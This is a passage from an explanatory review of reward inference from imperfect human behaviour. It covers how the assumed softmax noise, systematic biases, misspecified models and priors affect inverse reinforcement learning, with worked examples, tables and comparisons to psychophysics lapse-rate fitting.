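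Reddy and colleagues then used the estimated beliefs to infer rewards in new tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning failed under the assumption that the player understood the buttons, but recovered accurate rewards with the estimated internal model. They also tried inferring beliefs and rewards at the same time, with a variant of the method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016). This variant did better than chance but much worse than their two-step method, which had the advantage of some tasks with known rewards. They connect the difficulty with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that it is impossible to infer both how rational people are and what they want from behaviour alone.

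### A lunar lander that seems slower than it is

Reddy and colleagues then studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. Nine landing sites gave nine tasks with known rewards. Each person played 45 games alone and 45 with assistance, and the order varied between players.

To estimate the players' beliefs, the researchers drew 100 random settings for seven features of the game's physics and looked for those that would make the players' actions closest to optimal. Game speed mattered most, and the players' actions suited a slower game than the one they were playing. The assistance used the estimated beliefs to calculate where a player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would bring the craft closest to that point under the game's real physics.

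With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. An analysis of variance gave F(1, 11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, with p < 0.0001 for both. Players took 84 actions per minute, up from 18 without assistance, and the craft moved 30% more slowly on average. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant.

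The improvement shows that the estimate was useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players held a false belief. Someone who understood the physics but reacted too slowly might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who know the real physics may plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much thought. Each player's estimate matched the estimate from earlier players' games, which could reflect either a shared belief or a shared limit on reaction time. Slowing the craft might have helped in either case. Because the noise level was fixed, the study did not test whether a noisier player with correct beliefs would fit the records equally well.

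### Using goals that the observer already knows

Sport offers other tasks with known rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server receives 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer from the server's choices how the server thinks each serve direction affects the chance of winning. If the server also wants to save energy or entertain the crowd, the estimated beliefs will be wrong.

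Earlier researchers used behaviour in tasks with known rewards to fit a softmax temperature or an internal model, and Shah and colleagues used such tasks to learn planning biases. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead trains a model to map behaviour directly to rewards, so the observer no longer has to decide which errors are noise and which are false beliefs. But the model has to learn from examples how errors relate to goals, so we should expect it to be less reliable for people whose errors differ from those in the training data.

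### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

When the observer knows neither the rewards nor the beliefs, there are far more unknowns than behaviour can determine. Rawat and Rust count 75 free numbers in a policy for 25 states and four actions, but 2,576 in the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it, even after the analyst normalises the rewards. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This assumption removes 2,500 of the unknowns, but it also rules out false beliefs.

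Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the assumption adjustable. They estimate the reward function and the internal model together by maximising the average of

ln π(a | s) + λ ln T(s′ | s, a)

over the recorded steps. The first term rewards explanations that make the recorded actions probable. The second rewards beliefs that predict what actually happened next. The number λ expresses how accurate the observer expects the actor's beliefs to be, and the observer chooses it in advance. The method also fixes the discount factor and the softmax noise.

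The second term is necessary because a high reward at the destination and too much optimism about getting there can both make an action look attractive. Suppose an explanation gives a 10% chance to a move that never happens, which lowers the probability of every recorded move from 1 to 0.9. The penalty is 0.105λ nats per step. With λ = 10, the explanation makes up for this only if it makes the recorded actions at least 2.9 times as probable at each step. With λ = 0.001, almost any improvement in fit is enough.

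Wei and colleagues tested three values of λ on a 5 × 5 grid, using 100 trajectories of 50 steps. The expert was heading for the top-right corner and could not move diagonally. The researchers expressed the reward as the probability that each square was the target, so a perfect estimate would assign 1 to that corner and 0 to every other square.

| λ | Estimated probability for the corner | Estimated beliefs |
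|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.21 | Many impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | Fewer impossible moves |
| 10 | 0.41 | Fewest impossible moves |

With the weakest prior, the method gave high rewards to squares far from the goal and attributed part of the expert's behaviour to false optimism. All three versions still identified the corner as the most likely target.

This experiment tested whether the prior prevents the method from inferring false beliefs the actor doesn't have, but not what happens when the actor is mistaken. In that case, a large λ would force the internal model to match reality, and the reward function would have to explain the errors. Wei and colleagues leave choosing a suitable prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

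Their main goal was to learn policies that perform well, and on simulated robots their methods outperformed earlier ones in six of nine settings. When λ is large, the estimated internal model is accurate where there are data and pessimistic elsewhere. This makes the learned policy cautious in unfamiliar situations, but the pessimism comes from the algorithm, so it shouldn't count as evidence of what the expert believed.

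### Separating uncertainty from careless movement

Someone can also have correct beliefs about the rules and still be unsure about the current situation. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) studies a task in which a firefly flashes briefly on the ground and the player has to stop close to where it was. There are no landmarks, so players have to judge their position from how the ground seems to move past them.

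*Inverse rational control* assumes that the player chooses the best action according to an internal model that may be wrong. The observer knows the real rules of the task and estimates the player's version of them, the noise in the player's senses, and the player's subjective rewards. Kwon and colleagues first train a neural network to play well under every internal model in a chosen family. They then repeatedly simulate what the player might have perceived and adjust the estimates to make the recorded actions more probable.

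The method recovered the right values for simulated players. These players came from the same family of models that the method assumes, so the test didn't include mistakes that the method doesn't model. The method has no parameter for random slips by the player, so these slips could distort its estimates of perception, belief or reward.

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, 2023) estimates movement noise as well. In one example, a person wants to reach a target in the dark part of a room with a light on one side. The person can first walk towards the light to get a better idea of where they are, and an observer may wrongly conclude that they like being near the light.

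Straub and colleagues simulated 100 walks by an agent that had no such preference but whose perception became less precise with distance from the light. Their method correctly attributed the detour to uncertainty. A baseline that didn't represent the agent's uncertainty wrongly inferred a preference for the lit part of the room. The detour improved the agent's chances of reaching the target, so this systematic behaviour wasn't a mistake.

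In a second task, a simulated arm with two joints reached for targets. The method estimated the penalties for effort and for still moving at the end, along with the noise in movement and in perception. Noise in movement appears in the record at once, whereas noise in perception affects how well stray movements are corrected. Over 100 sets of true values, with 50 movements for each, the median error was 11% for the new method and 93% for the baseline. In a navigation task, the errors were 31% and 199%.

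These results rely on knowing the form of the costs, the physics and the noise. Straub and colleagues also fix the weight on reaching the target at 1, which sets the scale of the other costs. They warn that with many more parameters, several combinations may explain the same movements. All their tests used simulated data.

The methods differ most in what the observer has to know or choose beforehand:

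| Method | Fixed in advance | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Form of the discounting curve; which places can have utility | Utilities, beliefs, impatience, type of planner, choice noise |
| Reddy and colleagues | Rewards in the training tasks; choice noise | Internal model |
| Wei and colleagues | Choice noise; discount factor; weight on accurate beliefs | Reward function, internal model |
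| Kwon and colleagues | Real rules of the task; family of internal models | Subjective rewards, internal model, perceptual noise |
| Straub and colleagues | Form of the physics, costs and noise; weight on reaching the target | Other costs, movement noise, perceptual noise |

### Recent results on identifying beliefs

Economists are still looking for conditions under which choices reveal false beliefs. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide how much effort to put into learning about their options. In models of this kind, choices look random partly because attention takes effort. The paper lets separate recorded variables affect how much effort attention takes and two parts of utility.

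It first considers the case where the analyst can observe all the ways people differ. Under weak assumptions, the analyst can then identify the cost of attention and one part of utility, even if people's beliefs are wrong and the analyst doesn't know them. Without knowing the beliefs, the analyst can identify only some features of the other part of utility. If other information is enough to determine that part fully, the choices also reveal the beliefs.

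*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers what an agent whose beliefs remain ambiguous might do in a new environment under any of the internal models that fit its past behaviour, instead of choosing one. These models can make different predictions. For example, the doubtful cook and the noisier cook attempted the soufflé equally often at first, but differed once both were convinced that the recipe was reliable.

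## Preference estimates with fixed and fitted noise

Most observers estimate noise only because they want to know what the actor prefers. For them, a wrong β matters only if it leads to a wrong reward function. An observer who suspects systematic errors but can't model them has to decide whether to fix β at a conventional value or fit it to the actor's behavior.

Many papers still leave β out of the softmax formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which infers what such agents value from their actions, uses β = 1 after trying several settings. Changing β altered the scale of the learned values but not the paper's main result.

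### Fitting β on tasks with known rewards

Ghosal, Zurek, Brown and Dragan tested this habit in 2022, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their simulated person moves around a 10 × 10 grid of squares in four colours, and the reward function gives each colour a value. The person can give three kinds of feedback: demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or stopping a robot partway along its route. After five pieces of feedback, the observer computes a posterior over 1,000 candidate reward functions. Three versions of the observer differ in what they know about the noise:

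- The *default* version assumes β = 1.
- The *fitted* version first collects five pieces of feedback for each of four reward functions that it already knows, and picks the β that makes this feedback most probable.
- The *oracle* knows the true β or, if the person is biased, the exact form of the bias.

The score is the regret of a robot that acts on the inferred reward function. A regret of 0 means the robot does as well as it would with the true reward function, and 1 means it does no better than moving at random.

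When the person followed softmax choice, the fitted β was off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and the fitted version did about as well as the oracle. The default version did much worse with people who were noisier than it assumed. With people who were more reliable than it assumed, its regret was about as low as the others', but its estimates of the colours' values were less accurate. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same asymmetry when it tested four assumed values of β on each of four simulated experts that ranged from random to optimal. Slightly underestimating an expert's rationality worked better than overestimating it.

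### Why overestimating β does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with three propositions, and the most important one concerns mistakes. Suppose the actor chooses c, although a better option c* was available according to the true reward function r*. The likelihood of the true reward function is then

P(c | r*, β) = exp(β r*(c)) / Σ exp(β r*(c′)) ≤ exp(β r*(c)) / exp(β r*(c*)) = exp(−β [r*(c*) − r*(c)])

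The inequality holds because the sum over all options c′ includes the term for c*. The last expression falls exponentially as β rises. If the mistake loses 1 unit of reward, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most 37% at β = 1 and at most 0.7% at β = 5.

Another proposition is that a higher β makes the observer more confident, but the proof covers only β = 0 and the limit as β goes to infinity. At β = 0, every choice is equally probable under every reward function, so the posterior equals the prior. In the limit, the posterior rules out every reward function under which the recorded choice wasn't the best. Between these extremes, confidence usually rises with β but can fall.

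The remaining proposition is too strong. It holds that if the actor never makes mistakes, the true reward function has the highest likelihood whatever β the observer assumes. But if a cook who prefers sugar by 0.5 units takes it once, a preference of 1 unit makes that choice more probable at β = 1 (73% against 62%). It is still true that, under the true reward function, the best choice is always at least as probable as it would be if the actor chose at random, and raising β never makes it less probable. Good choices are therefore never strong evidence against the true reward function, even if the assumed β is much too low.

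Suppose a cook prefers sugar to salt by 1 unit, and the observer considers an equally strong preference for salt just as likely. The cook then takes the salt by mistake. The observer's probability for the true preference falls from 50% to 38% if the observer assumes β = 0.5, to 27% at β = 1 and to 0.7% at β = 5. If the cook had taken the sugar, it would have risen to 62%, 73% and 99.3%. Assuming too low a β therefore slows learning, while assuming too high a β can make the observer almost certain of the wrong preference after a single mistake.

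### When a wrong β does no harm

These results seem to contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong β causes no error in how the inferred reward function ranks policies. The difference is whether the scale of the reward function can vary. Villin and colleagues note that rescaling the reward makes up for a wrong β if the observer allows rewards of that size. Ghosal and colleagues considered only reward functions of length 1, so rescaling could not make up for a wrong β.

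Take a shopper with β = 1 who values a step down in price at 0.8 and a step down in sugar at 0.6, which gives the two weights a length of 1. Each choice is between two cereals that differ in only one of these respects. The shopper picks the cheaper cereal 69.0% of the time and the one with less sugar 64.6% of the time. An observer with unlimited data who assumes β = 5 but allows any weights infers 0.16 and 0.12. Both are five times too small, but their ratio is right. If the observer insists on weights of length 1, the best fit depends on the assumed β:

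| Assumed β | Weight on price | Weight on sugar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| 1 (true) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 5.9 |

At β = 5, the model predicts that a shopper with two substantial preferences will make very few mistakes. The shopper makes many, and the model can fit them only by shrinking one of the weights. An assistant that used the last row would choose a cereal one step cheaper over one with two steps less sugar, though the shopper would prefer the one with less sugar. Assuming a β that is five times too low hardly changes the ratio of the weights.

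### Fitting β to a biased person

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases. A *myopic* person discounts later rewards too steeply. A person with an *extremal* bias judges a route mainly by its most rewarding moment. An *optimist* overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a *pessimist* underestimates it. All of these simulated people chose by softmax with β = 1 but used distorted values, so no single β describes their behaviour correctly.

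Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and the extremal bias. It made no difference for optimism, where regret rose as the bias grew stronger. Even where fitting helped, regret often remained well above the oracle's. For a person with both myopia and an extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 for the oracle. The standard errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.12, so the difference between the fitted β and the oracle could easily be due to chance.

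Much of the benefit may come simply from lowering β. For a myopic person, the researchers found that changing the default β to 0.5 narrowed the performance gap between the default version and the other two, while raising it to 5 widened the gap.

Fitting can fail when the best β for a person changes with the reward function. For myopia, the best-fitting values were similar across reward functions, so a β fitted on known tasks carried over to new ones, but for optimism they varied much more. In this model, the better an outcome is, the more the optimist overestimates its probability, so a different reward function changes the optimist's errors as well as the goal.

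Fitting can also fail because every candidate reward function explains the biased behaviour about equally well, which leaves the observer little basis for choosing between them. The candidates all fitted the behaviour closely under extreme myopia (a discount factor of 0.1) and badly under extreme optimism or pessimism. A stable β doesn't prevent this problem, since the best-fitting values varied little at any level of extremal bias, including the levels where the fitted version did worse than the oracle.

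The only test with real people had seven participants. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the participant didn't press a key. For each reward function, they fitted β to the participant's feedback on the other four.

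Fitting β did significantly better than fixing it at 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. These p-values are probably too low, because the analysis treated the 35 combinations of person and reward function as separate trials, although each person contributed five of them. The study is reasonable evidence that β = 1 overestimates how well people act when they are struggling with awkward controls. But it doesn't show how much more accurate the estimates could have been, since nobody had a correct model of the participants' errors to compare with.

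The largest improvement came when the observer could also choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison (p = 0.0001). The assumed β then affects both which question the observer expects to be most informative and how it interprets the answer. In simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, but less informative when people were noisy. A noisy demonstrator may do many uninformative things, whereas a comparison limits the person to two options, which the observer can select. An observer who overestimates how well people demonstrate may therefore keep asking for demonstrations when a comparison would be more useful.

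### When modelling a bias as noise is worse than learning nothing

Chan, Critch and Dragan compared a wider range of biases in *Human irrationality* (2021). They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 possible reward functions. They simulated a fully rational person and eight departures from rationality, including softmax noise, optimism, overestimating one's control over events, and several forms of short-sightedness. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps and computed the exact posterior.

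Chan and colleagues scored each posterior by its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. An observer who ignores the data and keeps the uniform prior over the 64 reward functions has a log loss of ln 64, or 4.16. An observer has to be confidently wrong to do worse on average. For example, a posterior that gives the true reward function a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.9. The researchers found that an observer who treats a biased person as a softmax chooser with β = 10 can do worse on average than one who keeps the prior.

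Knowing only the type of bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed softmax. An observer could even mistake one kind of short-sightedness for another, assuming that the person discounted the future steeply when they planned only a few steps ahead, and still infer the reward more accurately than with softmax.

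Because the softmax model kept β fixed at 10, these results reflect the wrong type of model and possibly also too much confidence in it. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior, so the best β always does at least as well as the prior. Experiments by Ghosal and colleagues suggest that fitting β would often have recovered part of the loss.

An observer who correctly models a person's bias can even learn more from that person than from a rational one. For seven of the eight departures from rationality, Chan and colleagues found a strength at which the observer learned more about the reward from 30 steps of biased behaviour than from 30 steps of rational behaviour. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

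A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A car has to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the observer has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. The observer knows how many steps ahead the driver plans. A log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, would mean the observer had learned nothing.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true weights |
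|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever weight they put on speed. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preference for it. The similarities in the last column come from a second method, which started its search at the true weights, so they are a best case.

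Softmax noise can be informative in the same way. If one action is worth θ and the other is worth 0, a rational person takes the first whenever θ is positive, so an observer can't tell from their choices how large θ is. A softmax chooser takes the first action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), so an observer who knows β can infer θ from the choices. An observer who has to estimate β from the same choices loses this advantage, because the choices depend only on the product of β and θ.

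All these results come from simulations. Chan and colleagues explain that they couldn't measure accuracy with real people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function.

### How fast the error in the reward grows

Every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, so observers need to know whether small errors in the model cause small or large errors in the inferred reward. Two groups of researchers have proved results on this question that appear to conflict.

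Skalse and Abate's first results, described in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), assume unlimited data and concern whether the inferred reward function is equivalent to the true one. The inference is highly sensitive to errors in the model if the observer assumes the actor is optimal, but it can tolerate at least moderate errors if the observer assumes softmax choice.

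Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper measures the error in the reward on a scale from 0 to 1. It shows that small changes in behaviour cause only small errors exactly when the model predicts policies that are far apart for any two reward functions that are far apart. Skalse and Abate proved that softmax choice fails this condition, as does any model whose predictions change continuously with the reward. For example, a faint preference for sugar and a faint preference for salt rank the jars in opposite orders, but both lead to almost random choices.

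Fixing the norm of the reward function doesn't solve this problem if the observer also allows potential shaping, because the shaping terms can make up nearly all of the norm while the part that reflects the actual preference stays small.

Shaping also explains why a tiny mistake about the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Payments that cancel at a discount factor of 0.95 leave a remainder at 0.951, equal to a thousandth of the payment at the next state. If that payment is 1,000, the remainder is 1 unit, which may be larger than the actor's real preferences. An observer who allows any reward function can't rule out payments of this size. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

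Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they began with a negative result. If actions are continuous, then for any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible actor whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward is far from the estimate. This actor differs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice.

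Their positive result describes the reward function by a list of parameters. If θ* is the true list and θ̃ is the estimate, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the KL divergence of the assumed policy from the real one at the true reward, averaged over the states the actor visits. The result has two conditions:

- Only one reward function fits the data best.
- The real and assumed policies are *strongly log-concave*. As the parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c.

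The second condition fails if raising a parameter first makes an action less attractive and then more attractive again.

For a cook who chooses between sugar and salt with β = 1, the only parameter is x, how much more the cook values sugar than salt. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking sugar, and it is at least 0.197 when x is between −1 and 1. Suppose the true x is 0.5. The model predicts that the cook takes sugar 62.2% of the time, but a small bias towards salt lowers this to 60.2%. D is 0.00085, so the estimate of x can be off by at most 0.093, and the actual error is 0.084.

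The guarantee weakens when preferences can be strong, because almost certain choices give a flatter curve. If x can be as large as 5, the minimum curvature falls to 0.0066, and the limit on the squared error is about 30 times higher.

### Why both results can be true

The two groups measure errors differently. For the cook who takes sugar 50.1% of the time, a bias of 0.2 percentage points changes the estimate of x from 0.004 to −0.004. This error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest possible by Skalse and Abate's, because it reverses the ranking. An assistant that acted on the wrong estimate would lose this cook 0.008 units of β × reward for every two dishes, which may well be negligible in a kitchen. But Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small errors in the reward, so their result doesn't limit how badly a policy trained on the estimate might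 perform elsewhere.

Skalse and Abate also consider a different set of reward functions from Hong and colleagues, who proved that D grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor. The reward functions in Hong and colleagues' experiments have one unknown number, such as the value of reaching a goal, so they cannot include large rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate's theorem about the discount factor relies on such rewards.

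The proportional limit can also be too loose to be useful. With four actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.949, it allows D to reach 3.1 nats. A model that always predicts all four actions with equal probability never has a divergence above ln 4, or 1.4 nats.

Skalse and Abate object that the best-fitting reward function is usually not unique, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues themselves describe a simple navigation task in which it doesn't, and warn that anyone who relies on their limit when its conditions fail could make catastrophic errors without noticing. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites both groups' work as evidence that reward inference can be very brittle.

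In experiments, Hong and colleagues got more encouraging results than the worst cases. They simulated people who were myopic, who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, or who were still learning to play Lunar Lander. The error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The observer started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in this imitation. The closer the model came to the human policy, the more accurate the inferred reward became. This was a favourable test, because every change moved the model directly towards the human policy. In practice, researchers don't know that policy, and may correct one error in their model while introducing another.

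### When no demonstrator is reliable

An observer who learns from several people can give each of them a different β. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, analysed a method that sets each person's β in advance, based on how far the observer thinks that person falls short of the best possible behaviour. The method then finds the single reward function that makes everyone's choices most probable. They proved that this reward function can be badly wrong even if one demonstrator is almost perfect.

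The proof uses a choice between two actions, such as taking sugar or salt. Suppose sugar is right for the recipe, and the two rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1. One cook takes sugar 99% of the time, and the observer assumes β = 5 for this cook. Thirteen other cooks always take salt, and the observer assumes β = 1 for them. If the observer sees the same number of choices from each cook, the best-fitting reward for salt is about 0.57 higher than the reward for sugar.

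A lower β makes each of the thirteen cooks' choices weaker evidence of a preference for salt, but with enough cooks this evidence still adds up. No positive β can describe someone who wants sugar but reliably takes salt.

Kim and colleagues propose a method without a noise model. The observer sets an upper limit on the reward each demonstrator's behaviour could be losing, and the method keeps only the reward functions consistent with all these limits. If the good cook loses at most 0.01, salt can be worth at most about 0.01 more than sugar. The limit for the other cooks is 1, which excludes nothing.

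Many reward functions remain, including one that values both jars equally. The method picks the one under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy by the most on average. If the baseline chooses at random, the method still favours salt in the kitchen example, but only by the 0.01 that the good cook's limit allows.

They compared the two methods on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and otherwise took the best route without shortcuts, so they all made systematic errors. The score measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the optimum under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this gap fell from 0.564 to 0.550 with the softmax method and from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new one. Together the demonstrators covered every shortcut, but the softmax method treated the routes they took most often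 as the most rewarding.

In another test, a small language model learned to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Its five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five tools and made errors with the others. With the softmax method, the model preferred the best solution to a nearly correct one only 32% of the time. Giving every solution the same score would have achieved 50%, and the new method averaged 70%. As in the experiments by Chan and colleagues, treating systematic errors as noise was worse than learning no preferences at all.

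The new method also relies on limits that the observer may not know. In that case, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results. In the grid experiment, they used a limit of 0.1 and β = 1 for everyone, so they did not test whether fitting β would have helped the softmax method.

In the kitchen, fitting each cook's β together with the reward function would make the estimate worse. The best fit would describe the thirteen cooks as reliable people who like salt, and the good cook as someone who chooses at random. Fitting β on a task with a known reward avoids this if the thirteen cooks are confusing the jars. They would bring salt when asked for sugar, so their fitted β would be 0. Their choices would then no longer count, and the good cook's choices would determine the estimate. But if the observer tested the cooks on jars they can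 tell apart, their fitted β would be high, and the observer would again conclude that salt belongs in the recipe.

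## What priors and regularisation can and cannot do

When a record is short, the explanation of a repeated mistake depends heavily on what the observer assumed beforehand. In ten trials of the colour-blind sorter example, the worker correctly puts eight green objects in the green bin, then puts two red objects there as well. The observer knows the right bin for each colour and wants to know whether the worker can tell the colours apart.

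### Ten trials and three verdicts

Let ε be the probability that the worker takes an action they did not intend. With four possible actions, ε is three quarters of the slip rate η, and each of the three unintended actions has probability ε/3. If the worker is colour-blind, all ten actions were intended, so the record has probability (1 − ε)¹⁰. If not, two were slips, and the probability is (1 − ε)⁸(ε/3)².

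The observer doesn't know ε and needs a prior for it. A *Beta(a, b)* distribution is convenient because it works as if the observer had already seen a unintended actions and b intended ones. It has a mean of a/(a + b). The eight green objects add 8 to b under either explanation, so the probability that the first red object goes in the green bin is

- (b + 8)/(a + b + 8), if the worker is colour-blind;
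- a/(3(a + b + 8)), if the worker sees the colour and slips.

The first is 3(b + 8)/a times the second. This red object then counts as one more intended action if the worker is colour-blind, and as one more slip if not. The ratio for the second red object is therefore 3(b + 9)/(a + 1). Multiplying the two ratios gives the *Bayes factor*, the number of times more probable the whole record is with the blind spot than without it:

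9(b + 8)(b + 9) / (a(a + 1))

Suppose the observer initially gives the blind spot a probability of 1 in 100. Three priors on ε lead to three different conclusions:

| Prior on ε | Mean | Mean after the green objects | Ratio, first red object | Ratio, second red object | Probability of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 7% | 39 | 27 | 91% |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 50% | 10% | 27 | 15 | 80% |
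| Beta(8, 12) | 40% | 29% | 7.5 | 7 | 35% |

The flat prior has the highest mean, but it carries only as much weight as two earlier actions, so eight correct ones are enough to bring its mean down to 10%. Beta(8, 12) carries as much weight as twenty, so the observer still expects many slips when the red objects arrive. In every row, the second mistake is weaker evidence than the first, because the first also makes a high slip rate more plausible.

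More green objects would bring the three observers' probabilities closer together. If the worker had sorted 80 green objects, 72 of them correctly, before the two red ones, the probabilities would be 87%, 85% and 70%. The green objects contain information about the noise but none about the blind spot, so they can't correct a bad prior on the blind spot. If the first observer had started at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the ten trials would have given a probability of 10% instead of 91%.

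### Priors on the inverse temperature

Ramakrishnan and colleagues recommended strong priors for very noisy data, and there are several ways to build one. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, used a gamma distribution, a flexible prior for positive numbers, for the inverse temperature β. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a reward function and a value of β from their priors.
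2. Work out the softmax policy that follows from them, and the probability it gives to the recorded actions.
3. If this probability is higher than under the current candidate, switch to the new one. If it is lower, switch with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

After many rounds, the candidates the algorithm has visited approximate the joint posterior over the reward function and β. (The published version also divides by the prior density in step 2, which would cancel the prior because the candidates are already drawn from it.) Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that their approach could recover an actor's preferences accurately even if the actor pursued them badly.

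A prior on β can't remove the scale ambiguity, though. Suppose the priors make a cook with β = 2 who prefers sugar by 1 unit three times as probable as a cook with β = 1 who prefers it by 2. Both cooks choose sugar with the same probability, so the first will still be three times as probable after any number of observed choices. That ratio comes entirely from the priors, even though it may look like an estimate of the noise.

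It can also be hard to say what a reasonable β would be. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis mention the alternative of putting the prior on how far the actor's policy falls short of the best one. They introduced such a prior later that year in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) and argued that it is more natural to specify.

### How psychologists handle lapses

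The lapse rate in experiments on perception provides a well-studied parallel. When a person has to choose between two answers, researchers fit this curve:

P(correct) = 0.5 + (0.5 − λ) × F(x)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus. F rises from 0 to 1 as x increases, and its threshold and slope measure the person's sensitivity. The lapse rate λ is the share of answers that are still wrong however strong the stimulus is.

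Many researchers used to fix λ at zero. *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2000) shows how a single mistake can then distort the fit. In its example, a person completes six blocks of 50 trials. They answer the first 49 trials with the strongest stimulus correctly, then blink on the 50th and guess wrong. With λ fixed at zero, this one answer lowers the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560. The curve that fitted the earlier answers gives such a mistake a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make the mistake less improbable. If λ can take any value from 0 to 0.06, its estimate is 0.014 and the estimated slope is 1.062, close to the original.

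Wichmann and Hill then ran 672,000 simulated experiments with true lapse rates from 0 to 5%. Fixing the fitted lapse rate λ at zero lowered the typical slope estimate by up to 30%. Adding trials only narrowed the spread around the wrong value, and the true value was often outside the 95% interval. With the narrow prior, the estimates had almost no bias once there were at least 480 trials.

They also tried fixing λ at a small positive value. This worked only if the true lapse rate was within about one percentage point of that value, but one of the researchers had seen fitted values for a single person range from 0 to 5%. Even with the narrow prior, the estimates of λ were poor, because lapses are rare and most can't be distinguished from ordinary mistakes. This didn't matter to Wichmann and Hill, who included λ only to protect the estimates of the threshold and slope. GEM's noise parameter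 similarly protected its blind-spot estimates.

*The psychometric function: The lapse rate revisited* (Nicolaas Prins, 2012) reproduced the bias that comes from fixing λ at zero, but also found systematic bias in both thresholds and slopes when λ could vary, as Wichmann and Hill had suggested it should. This second bias was especially large when an adaptive method chose the stimuli. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, explains that if few or no trials use stimuli strong enough for performance to level off, the data contain almost no information about lapses. Letting λ vary then produces an estimate of λ that is confounded with the other parameters.

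*Categorical phoneme labeling in children with dyslexia* warns that a prior on the curve's upper and lower limits can bias the slope if it is too broad or too narrow. The researchers therefore chose theirs by cross-validation, testing how well each prior predicted answers left out of the fit. This is a sensible way to choose a prior for prediction, but it can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same answers.

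Priors can also come from background knowledge. *The psychophysics of sugar concentration discrimination and contrast evaluation in bumblebees* gives 1 to 10% as the usual range of human lapse rates, but uses a Beta(2, 20) prior for bees because they may make more errors while exploring. If our observer used this prior for the sorter's ε, the probability of a blind spot after the ten trials would be 92%. With a flat prior that stops at 6%, like Wichmann and Hill's, it would be 99%, which is too high if the sorter is less careful than a trained participant in a perception experiment.

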